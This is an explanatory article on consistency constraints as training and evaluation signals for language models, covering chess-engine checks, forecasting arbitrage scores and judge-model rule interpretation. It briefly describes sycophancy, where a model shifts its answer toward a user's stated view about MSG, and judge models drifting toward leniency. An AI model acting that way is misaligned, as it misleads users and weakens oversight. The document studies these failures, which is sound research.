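# Consistency constraints and cross-examination between models as training signals

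## Training on relations between answers when no answer key exists

Consistency training is a family of methods for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on how their answers fit together. These methods reward a model when its answers to related questions agree, or train it to imitate answers that agree. Most other training compares each answer with ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the model. Consistency training doesn't need ground truth, so it can be used where nobody has an answer key. Researchers also use the relations between answers to test models without training them.

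Suppose a model says that a certain party has a 60% chance of winning the next election, and in a separate conversation says that the party has a 60% chance of *not* winning. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%. We can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about the election, but we can't tell which from the pair alone. Both would be wrong if, for example, the party's chance of winning were really 85%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A trader could bet against that forecaster at a sure profit.

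Scoring reveals the mistake in giving a 60% chance both to the party winning and to it losing, even though a probability isn't right or wrong in the way that "Paris" is. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), and lower is better. Whether the party wins or loses, the two 60% forecasts score a total of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Two 50% forecasts would total 0.50 either way, which is better. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a general version of this result for every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Under any such rule, for any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and scores better in every possible outcome. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and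 Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

The guaranteed gain is small, though. Moving from 60/60 to 50/50 improves the score by 0.02. Moving to 60/40 improves it by 0.20 if the party wins and worsens it by 0.20 if it doesn't, and moving to 40/60 does the reverse. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing which answer to change.

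### What ordinary training needs

Developers mostly shape a language model's behaviour in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning they collect questions $x$ with target answers $y$ and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the targets become more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answer $\hat y$, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

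$$\max_\theta \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\text{reward}(x,\hat y)\right]$$

The reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency. They point out that every term in either formula's sum contains a single question and a single answer. The two 60% forecasts would enter as separate items, and no term would reflect the conflict between them. In their example, one user asks the model to confirm that the food additive MSG is safe and just adds flavour, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. Another user asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees that one should not eat too much. Each reply can earn a good rating on its own.

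Both formulas also assume that somebody can supply the target or the score, which is hard or impossible for at least three kinds of question. The first kind requires skill beyond the human level. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use the example of chess engines. Anyone can see who won the game, but no human can say whether the engine correctly evaluated a position halfway through. The second kind concerns the far future, where the answer arrives too late. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, which can be used long before anyone can mark the forecasts themselves. The third kind involves contested judgments, such as the bail decisions that Fluri and colleagues mention. If a court jails a suspect, nobody will learn whether that suspect would have reoffended, and people disagree anyway about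 what a fair decision is.

Another model's judgment can substitute for a missing answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) prompt an evaluator model with questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use its probability of a positive judgment as the reward. They report accuracy comparable to training with labels. However, this method may still evaluate each answer in isolation, and its success depends on the quality of the evaluator's judgment. Consistency constraints require only a judgment about how answers relate, which can be made without deciding whether any one of them is correct.

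### Relations between questions and relations between answers

A consistency constraint is a rule of the following form. If several questions stand in a relation $R$, their answers must stand in a relation $S$:

$$R(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

In the election case, $R$ is "the second question is the negation of the first" and $S$ is "the two probabilities sum to 1". A consistency check tests such a rule on one specific set of questions.

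Fluri and colleagues accept a rule of this form only if $S$ holds of the *true* answers whenever $R$ holds of the questions, even if nobody knows those answers. So if $R$ holds and the model's answers don't satisfy $S$, at least one of them is wrong.

The proof therefore holds only if the rule does, and some rules are open to dispute. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied models that judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks a set of rules. Their constraint, which seems uncontroversial, is that a reply that breaks any one rule breaks the set. In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 finds a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but finds none when given the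 whole set, which includes that rule.

A judge that excuses something in context might be reading the rules properly, since lawyers routinely interpret a provision in light of the ones around it. Liao and colleagues concede that theirs is only one possible definition of inconsistency. They do rule out errors in combining the verdicts, because the judges' overall verdicts almost perfectly match their rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response. What changes is how the judges interpret individual rules when they see them together. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the people who wrote the rules meant each one to hold regardless of the others. Negation doesn't raise this question, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

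The first of two common families of constraint is *invariance*, which requires the answer to stay the same when the question changes in an irrelevant way. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is the change, then $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. For example, whether MSG is safe doesn't depend on what the user believes, so changing the user's stated opinion should not change the substance of the reply. Shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want is called sycophancy, and Pres and colleagues treat it as a failure of invariance.

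An *equivariance* requires the answer to change in a set way, so that $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $g'$ is the matching change to the answer. In the simplest case, negating the question must change the probability from $p$ to $1-p$. A model that answered 60% both times treated an equivariance as an invariance. Pres and colleagues also apply the idea to newly learned facts. If training has taught a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, the model should now reject statements that contradict this. Their sample fact is false, because Japan has had emperors since Meiji, and the constraint spreads a false statement to related statements as readily as a true one.

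Many useful constraints are looser than those in either family. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. This inequality allows any answer from 50% to 100%.

### Three ways to put a constraint into training

To train on a constraint one needs a number. Pres and colleagues use a function $\phi$ that takes in a whole group of questions and answers at once:

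$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right] - 1$$

The bracket equals 1 when the implication holds and 0 when it fails, so $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent group and −1 for a violation. A short program can compute $\phi$ when the answers are probabilities. For free text, a language model often has to check whether the answers agree, and it can make mistakes.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the objective is the average $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ over the answers the model might give. With this $\phi$, the average is the negative of the probability of a violation. Suppose a model answers only yes or no, and says yes 60% of the time to both "Will the party win?" and "Will the party fail to win?". If it answers the two questions independently, it says yes to both in 36% of cases and no to both in 16%, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi] = -0.52$.

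Raising this number alone would be a poor idea, because a model can easily be consistent without giving useful answers. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything, for example, never breaks the negation rule. Pres and colleagues therefore also keep an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which can be supervised fine-tuning on whatever questions have known answers, or a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. They combine the two in three ways.

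The strictest treats consistency as a hard constraint. In their March 2026 preprint Pres and colleagues write it as

$$\max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})] = 0$$

Training with a hard constraint means considering only weights with which the model never violates the constraint, and choosing the best of those by the ordinary objective. This is hard to do because training makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that improves the score, and an all-or-nothing condition generally supplies no direction. In practice, people enforce hard constraints when the model is running, by discarding answers that fail.

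A softer version adds inconsistency to the objective as a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})]\right]$$

Each violation adds a penalty of $\lambda$, which the developer chooses. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more contradictions training allows for the sake of the ordinary objective. Reinforcement learning can use $\phi$ directly as the reward. However, the reward applies to the whole group, so every answer in a contradictory group receives the same low reward, including any correct ones.

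The remaining version moves the model towards the nearest consistent distribution. It goes back to Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, who developed it for statistical models with hidden variables. Let $Q$ be the set of all ways of answering the questions that satisfy the constraint. Find the member $q$ of $Q$ closest to the model's present behaviour, and pull the model towards it:

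$$\max_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Pres and colleagues print a plus sign before this term, but they describe making the distance small, which requires a minus sign. The usual shortcut is to sample answers from the model, keep the groups of answers that pass the check, and fine-tune on those.

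The shortcut favours whichever answer the model leaned towards more heavily at the start, without using any evidence about the election. For the yes/no model above, the consistent pairs "will win" and "won't win" each have a 24% chance of appearing, so they are equally common after filtering and the model ends up at 50/50. If the model had instead said yes to the first question 90% of the time and yes to the second 60% of the time, "will win" would appear in 36% of cases and "won't win" in 6%. Fine-tuning that reproduces the filtered answers would then leave the model saying "will win" about 86% of the time, and a second round would raise that to 97%.

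### Four uses of a constraint

The least invasive use of a consistency check is to find errors. The tester notes the violations and changes nothing. Fluri and colleagues did this with chess engines. Cross-examination, in which one model questions another about a claim to look for a contradiction, works on the same principle. Liao and colleagues ran six judge models on 500 scenarios and compared each overall verdict with the verdicts on the separate rules. The overall and separate verdicts disagreed in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules in the set, and in 40–80% with all 57. Nearly all the shifts on individual rules were towards leniency, which a count of contradictions alone would not have shown.

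A constraint can also correct a model's answers at run time without changing its weights. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model logically related questions and adjusts its forecasts to make them more consistent, much as a trader would close the gap between two inconsistent prices.

Agreement between answers can also be used to choose pseudo-labels, which are training targets that come from a model and are not known to be correct. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to the same question and train the model to prefer the most frequent final answer over the least frequent. ("Self-consistency" here means agreement between repeated attempts at one question, which is narrower than the sense Pres and colleagues use.) The results depend a good deal on whose agreement picks the label. In *LLMs as a Jury*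 (2026), rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer raised its score on a set of mathematics problems by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for matching the consensus of other models and 5.5 for giving the correct answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but the proposed explanation is plausible, namely that a model's repeated attempts share its systematic errors and other models share fewer of them.

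Finally, the constraint can be used to update a model's weights without choosing a best answer by majority. Someone then has to decide which of the conflicting answers should change. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to make its verdicts on the full ruleset match its verdicts on single rules, and report that such training can reduce inconsistency substantially. They add that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Both directions satisfy the constraint, but one produces a stricter judge and the other a more lenient one. Other settings have a natural choice. In bias-augmented consistency training, for example, the answer to a question without a misleading hint is the target for the same question with the hint.

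### What a contradiction proves and agreement does not

All four uses depend on the fact that, if a constraint is sound, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, while agreement alone does not prove that the answers are right.

Passing consistency checks has two limits as evidence about a model. First, a model that passes every check run so far may still fail the next one. Fluri and colleagues note that a single counterexample establishes that a model is inconsistent, while proving that it is consistent is hard for most properties. Second, even a perfectly consistent model may be mistaken. A forecast of 85% for a win and 15% for no win satisfies the negation rule, and so does 15% and 85%, but they can't both be good forecasts. Logic can rule out 60% for each, but it can't rank the forecasts that are consistent. By the second half of the theorem of Predd and colleagues, if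 two different sets of forecasts both obey the laws of probability, each scores better than the other in at least one possible outcome.

At the extreme, a model might give 100% to a win that doesn't happen and 0% to its negation. This pair of forecasts passes the negation check but has a total Brier penalty of 2, the maximum for two forecasts. The contradictory pair, with 60% on each, would have a penalty of 0.52.

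## Finding errors in superhuman models through logical checks

People who can't judge a model's decision may still be able to judge whether two of its decisions are consistent. Fluri and colleagues built their method on this idea. In chess, for example, turning the board around when there are no pawns doesn't change who is winning. If a top engine's assessment changes anyway, even a beginner can spot the mistake, though the engine is far stronger than any human. Software engineers call this general approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose individual outputs are hard to verify.

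The team tried the method on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments. Only the chess engines were superhuman, but people couldn't easily grade the language models' answers in the other two areas either.

### Chess positions

Most of the chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. It scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win), after a search whose length the user sets. The main tests allowed it to examine 400 positions per search.

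Take two positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, with Leela's scores $y_1$ and $y_2$. One of the rules was:

- $R$: $x_1$ has no pawns and no castling rights, and $x_2$ is $x_1$ rotated by 180°, with the same player to move.
- $S$: $y_1 = y_2$.

$R$ implies $S$ for the true scores because all chess moves except pawn moves and castling work the same way in every direction. Pawns advance in only one direction, and castling needs the king and rook on their starting squares. Without pawns or castling, every possible game from $x_1$ has a rotated version from $x_2$ with the same result. In the published examples, rotating the board or swapping the two sides changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. When two estimates of the same chance differ by 69 points, at least one must be wrong by 34.5 points or more.

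Fluri and colleagues also checked whether Leela's score stays the same when White and Black exchange positions or when a player makes the only legal move, and whether it stays approximately the same when a player makes the move Leela recommends. The table shows the share of positions on which Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Relation | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
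|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Serious failures are rare. About 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected positions reached a gap of 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win. The positions in that row had more chances to fail, because the test applied seven random transformations to each one and kept the largest difference. Rare errors can still lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

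Longer searches reduced failures, but less than proportionally. When Leela examined eight times as many positions, failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

The team then tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, both tuned to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network gave a board and its rotated or reflected copy scores more than 0.5 apart in 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the version with handwritten evaluation rules. But the handwritten version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength. When it searched only as much as the neural version, its failure rate rose to 6.9%. Engines that win equally often can therefore differ considerably in consistency, which counting wins alone would not reveal.

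### Forecasts of future events

To test forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 sets of related questions (1,220 in total) and put them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. They scored violations of each check from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Relation | Sets | Violation score | Strong, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong, GPT-4 |
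|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 175 | $\lvert P(A)+P(\text{not }A)-1\rvert$ | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four phrasings of one question | 104 | highest minus lowest forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall | 50 | $(1-\rho)/2$ | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | $\sqrt{\lvert P(A\mid B)P(B)-P(B\mid A)P(A)\rvert}$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third row covers questions such as what the men's 100-metre world record will be in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The record can't get slower. Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which equals 1 when all five forecasts come in the right order. It depends only on their order, so swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years gives a violation score of only 0.05, however far apart the two forecasts are. In the last row, $P(A\mid B)$ is the probability of $A$ if $B$ happens. Both products give the probability that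 $A$ and $B$ both happen, so they must be equal.

Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved clearly on every check except Bayes' rule, and suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. GPT-4 did not improve on the 51 Bayes' rule sets, but its high rate of strong violations there comes partly from the square root in the violation measure. A violation of Bayes' rule counts as strong once the two products differ by 4 percentage points, whereas the forecasts for an event and its negation must add up to 20 points more or less than 100%. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

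Random variation explains only a small part of the results. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked an identically worded question four times, 6% of the sets showed a strong violation, compared with about 30% for paraphrases. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation scores occurred because it overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the opposite event. GPT-4 didn't have this problem.

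The team also tried to reduce the inconsistency by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and make its two answers sum to 1. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise comes from five sets of questions, and it reversed when the team allowed more randomness in the answers, so it isn't good evidence that the instructions did harm. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes the others.

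### Legal judgments

For one legal test, Fluri and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. It was right in about 82% of test cases. They then took 500 cases, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one randomly chosen fact at a time, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. The model's verdict changed only where its original predicted probability of a violation was close to 50%.

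For the other test they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release defendants on bail. They used the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered copies of each, five with a better criminal record and five with a worse one. The rule for a worse record was:

- $R$: $x_2$ describes the same defendant as $x_1$, with an additional felony on the record.
- $S$: if the answer to $x_1$ is "no bail", the answer to $x_2$ is not "bail".

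The description contained only the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences, so no other fact could justify a more lenient answer to $x_2$. In one published example, the model denied a suspect bail but approved it when the suspect had committed an additional crime. At least one of those decisions must be wrong, although the rule does not determine whether this defendant deserves bail.

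Fluri and colleagues report violations for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%. Most of these involve a third answer, "undecided", which the model sometimes gave although the instructions allowed only yes or no. Outright reversals affected only about 0.6% of suspects, with three decisions going from no to yes when the record got worse and seven going from yes to no when it got better. They suggest that with so few facts, a model can easily apply a simple rule, which will be mostly consistent even if it is legally unsound.

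### Searching for violations on purpose

When errors are this rare, most random samples reveal none, so Fluri and colleagues searched for them in chess with a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidates by selection and random change. They started with 1,000 random positions and measured how much Leela's score changed when each board was turned by 180°. They favoured the positions with the largest changes, exchanged pieces between them, altered the results slightly, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting over.

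Random sampling of 50,000 positions found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of them. Three runs of the genetic algorithm with the same budget found such gaps in 0.08%, 0.09% and 0.2%. The team reports this as up to nine times as many failures, but 0.01% is only about five positions, so the multiple is very uncertain. The algorithm found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling (about 9% of positions against 15%), which makes sense because it was searching for large ones.

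In the human-rights test, the team looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most, then reworded that fact. This overturned 50% of the "no violation" verdicts and 7% of the "violation" verdicts. The genetic algorithm needs only the engine's scores, but this search needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

### When a contradiction is a false alarm

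A violation doesn't show an error if the questions don't actually stand in the relation $R$, which can easily happen with paraphrases. In one example that Fluri and colleagues publish, the original question asks whether armed conflict between the US and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, and the supposed paraphrase asks about at least 100 *casualties*, a word that often includes the wounded. On that reading, a forecaster who gives 10% to the deaths and 14% to the casualties has made no mistake, but the check records a violation of 0.04. The team acknowledges that its manual review may have missed some unsound paraphrases.

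A later test, in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), contains a similar pair. It treats "Will courts block" and "Will courts strike down" certain restrictions on postal voting as the same question. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as probable. Qwen 2.5, an open model, gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which may well be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 30% and 35%, which is a mistake whether the two questions are equivalent or blocking is the broader one.

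A negated question can also fail to cover every remaining case. Fluri and colleagues correctly negate "over half of the US Senate" being women as "less than or equal to half". If they had written "less than half", neither question would have covered a Senate with exactly 50 women. A forecaster might coherently give 10% to more than half, 85% to less than half and 5% to exactly half, but the check would have flagged the first two forecasts because they sum to 95% instead of 100%.

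Fluri and colleagues asked about bail because they needed a rule that holds for every defendant. Earlier studies had asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. A longer record usually suggests a higher risk, but not necessarily for every defendant, so predicting a lower risk for someone with a worse record wouldn't prove an error.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier set of tests on Stockfish. They found far fewer violations in realistic positions and with deeper searches, and none beyond a certain depth. They conclude that testers must verify each relation against the specifics of the domain. A contradiction at a shallow depth still proves that one of the shallow scores is wrong, but it matters little to somebody who always runs deeper searches.

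### What the checks leave open

Even a real violation doesn't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong. The checkmate answers that question for Leela's rook move, but with two conflicting forecasts about 2035, a tester has to find new evidence or wait.

Passing a consistency check can't certify a model either. In the chess experiments, random sampling of 50,000 positions found no gap above 1, the distance between a draw and a win, but one run of the genetic algorithm with the same engine and budget found a gap above 1.

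The method also assumes that the true answers don't change during testing. If people act on a forecast, the forecast may change the outcome, and several different forecasts might each come true if announced. Fluri and colleagues say their checks don't account for this.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave similar chess checks to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At most 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs received scores within three pawns of each other (engines measure an advantage in pawns). When the researchers swapped the sides, mirrored the board or described the position in words, between 13.0% and 40.9% of the pairs with usable scores differed by more than three pawns. These results are much worse than Leela's, but the models are weak judges of chess, and five of the six answered without reasoning first.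 Many couldn't read the rotated board. In 818 answers, they rejected a legal position, claiming that one side had more than one king.

Models' forecasts also still conflict. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 on paraphrases, negations and nested events, with ten scenarios for each. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and relation. For example, Gemini gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. But Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small. Gemini also gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55% to anyone else winning, which would not have been a strong violation under the 2023 criterion.

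Larger gaps also persist. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured an average squared error of 0.047 on negated questions for a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. The probabilities of a question and its negation should sum to 100%, and this error would result if every pair's sum were off by about 22 percentage points, though a few very large misses could produce the same average.

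Newer models do well but not perfectly on questions of pure logic. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 350 questions, each with logically related rewordings. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across the rewordings for only 86.6%. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent for 60.3%, or 85.4% when it reasoned first. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% at applying a stated definition of negation. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that only 28.9–62.6% of answers changed when the question was negated, across a range of open and commercial models.

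Larger models aren't reliably more consistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that they update their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' rule, but *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that they were often less consistent about implications.

These tests use different questions and thresholds from those of 2023, so they don't show how far the rate of violations has fallen, if it has. The best models now seem to make fewer basic mistakes with negation, but their answers in separate conversations still conflict. When Filbry and colleagues put the related questions in a single chat, violations dropped to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. But a model that can see its first answer can make the second fit it, even if the first was wrong, so testers looking for errors should ask the questions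 separately.

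## Measuring inconsistency in probabilities and comparing it with accuracy

Fluri and colleagues used a different violation score for each kind of check, so an average across checks means very little. Their negation score can also be the same for some very different contradictions. It is 0.1 for forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, and also for forecasts of 89% and 1%. The second pair is arguably much worse, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second implies only 1%.

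Paleka and colleagues designed scores that measure inconsistency in the same unit for every kind of check. They then tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves less also predict more accurately.

### Ten rules for probabilities

In the table, $F(P)$ is the probability a forecaster gives to $P$. The symbols $\lnot$, $\land$ and $\lor$ mean "not", "and" and "or", and $F(Q\mid P)$ is the probability of $Q$ if $P$ happens.

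| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P)+F(\lnot P)=1$ |
| Paraphrase ($P$ and $Q$ are equivalent) | $F(P)=F(Q)$ |
| Consequence ($P$ implies $Q$) | $F(P)\le F(Q)$ |
| And | $\max(F(P)+F(Q)-1,\,0)\le F(P\land Q)\le\min(F(P),F(Q))$ |
| Or | $\max(F(P),F(Q))\le F(P\lor Q)\le\min(1,\,F(P)+F(Q))$ |
| And-or | $F(P)+F(Q)=F(P\lor Q)+F(P\land Q)$ |
| But | $F(P\lor Q)=F(P)+F(\lnot P\land Q)$ |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\land Q)$ |
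| Double conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)\,F(R\mid P\land Q)=F(P\land Q\land R)$ |
| Expected evidence | $F(P)=F(P\mid Q)\,F(Q)+F(P\mid\lnot Q)\,(1-F(Q))$ |

The "but" rule holds because "P or Q" can come true in two separate ways: $P$ happens, or $Q$ happens but $P$doesn't. For expected evidence, one published example is about whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and how that depends on the Democrats winning the House of Representatives in 2026. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance, and gives the revenue target a 10% chance if they win and 20% if they don't. The overall forecast for the revenue target must then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

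### The profit a trader can lock in

The main score treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices never moved, a trader who found a contradiction could repeat the same winning bets forever, so every inconsistent forecaster would lose an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market whose prices respond to trades. A trader who moves the probability of an event from $F$ to $p$ earns $\log p-\log F$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)-\log(1-F)$ if it doesn't (with natural logarithms).

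The arbitrage score $V$ is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee by choosing new probabilities for the whole set of questions:

$$V=\max_{p}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i\left[\log p_i(\omega)-\log F_i(\omega)\right]$$

Here $\omega$ runs over every logically possible combination of outcomes, and $p_i(\omega)$ and $F_i(\omega)$ are the new and old probabilities of question $i$'s outcome in $\omega$. If the forecasts are consistent, the largest guaranteed profit is zero.

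For negation the problem has an exact solution. The trader moves $P$ to $p$ and $\lnot P$ to $1-p$. A higher $p$ brings more profit if $P$ happens and less if it doesn't, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives

$$p=\frac{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(\lnot P))}}{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(\lnot P))}+\sqrt{(1-F(P))F(\lnot P)}}$$

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(\lnot P))}+\sqrt{(1-F(P))F(\lnot P)}\right)$$

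Suppose a model gives 0.9 to $P$ and 0.3 to $\lnot P$. The products under the square roots are 0.63 and 0.03, and the roots are about 0.794 and 0.173, which sum to 0.967. The score is −2 log 0.967, or about 0.067, and the repaired forecasts are about 0.82 for $P$ and 0.18 for $\lnot P$. The 0.3 on $\lnot P$ implies 0.7 for $P$, and the repaired forecast for $P$ is the average of 0.9 and 0.7 taken in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

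Forecasts of 50% and 60% now score 0.010, and forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for giving the Democrats and Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. Near 0% and 100%, smaller gaps are enough to fail a check. Forecasts of 1% and 95% fall only 4 points short of 100% but score 0.016.

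Their other measure, the frequentist score, allows for random error. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Its answers would contradict each other slightly by chance. The score compares the contradiction in a set of forecasts with the amount that such sampling would typically produce. For negation it is

$$\frac{|F(P)+F(\lnot P)-1|}{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(P))+F(\lnot P)(1-F(\lnot P))+0.001}}$$

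A check fails above 0.129, which corresponds to a 99% confidence limit for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.36. The number of simulations was chosen to set how strict the check is, and isn't an estimate of any real model's noise.

### A guarantee for one score only

The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is at most 0, and higher is better. The trader's profit is exactly the rise in the total log score, so the repair from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.82 and 0.18 improves that total by 0.067 whatever happens. The repair is not guaranteed to improve the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The table also includes a simpler repair, the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.7.

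| | Original (0.90, 0.30) | Arbitrage repair (0.82, 0.18) | Simple average (0.80, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log score if $P$ is true | −0.462 | −0.395 | −0.446 |
| Total log score if $P$ is false | −3.507 | −3.439 | −3.219 |
| Mean Brier score if $P$ is true | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Mean Brier score if $P$ is false | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.640 |

If $P$ is false, the arbitrage repair makes the mean Brier score worse, from 0.65 to about 0.67. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues that some consistent forecasts beat the original under the Brier score. The forecasts 0.80 and 0.20 do, but the arbitrage repair picks different ones because it maximises the guaranteed gain in log score. After either repair, a model that was confidently wrong about $P$ still gives it a probability of at least 80%.

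The guarantee also covers only the pair as a whole, so the repair can make one of the two forecasts worse. If $P$ is true, the repair raises the Brier penalty on the question about $P$ from 0.01 to 0.03, and the gain comes entirely from the negated question.

### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions whose answers they could look up but the models could not have learned. They took 242 questions that resolved between May and August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. They also had a language model write questions from news articles about events in July and August 2024, and used 1,000 of these. A model with internet access supplied the answers to the news questions, and its error rate was below 5% in the team's tests.

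GPT-4o then turned these base questions into sets of related questions. For checks that need more than one base question, a model first rated how much sense each combination made, and the team kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check. This removed questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. Another model call rejected sets whose questions weren't related in the intended way.

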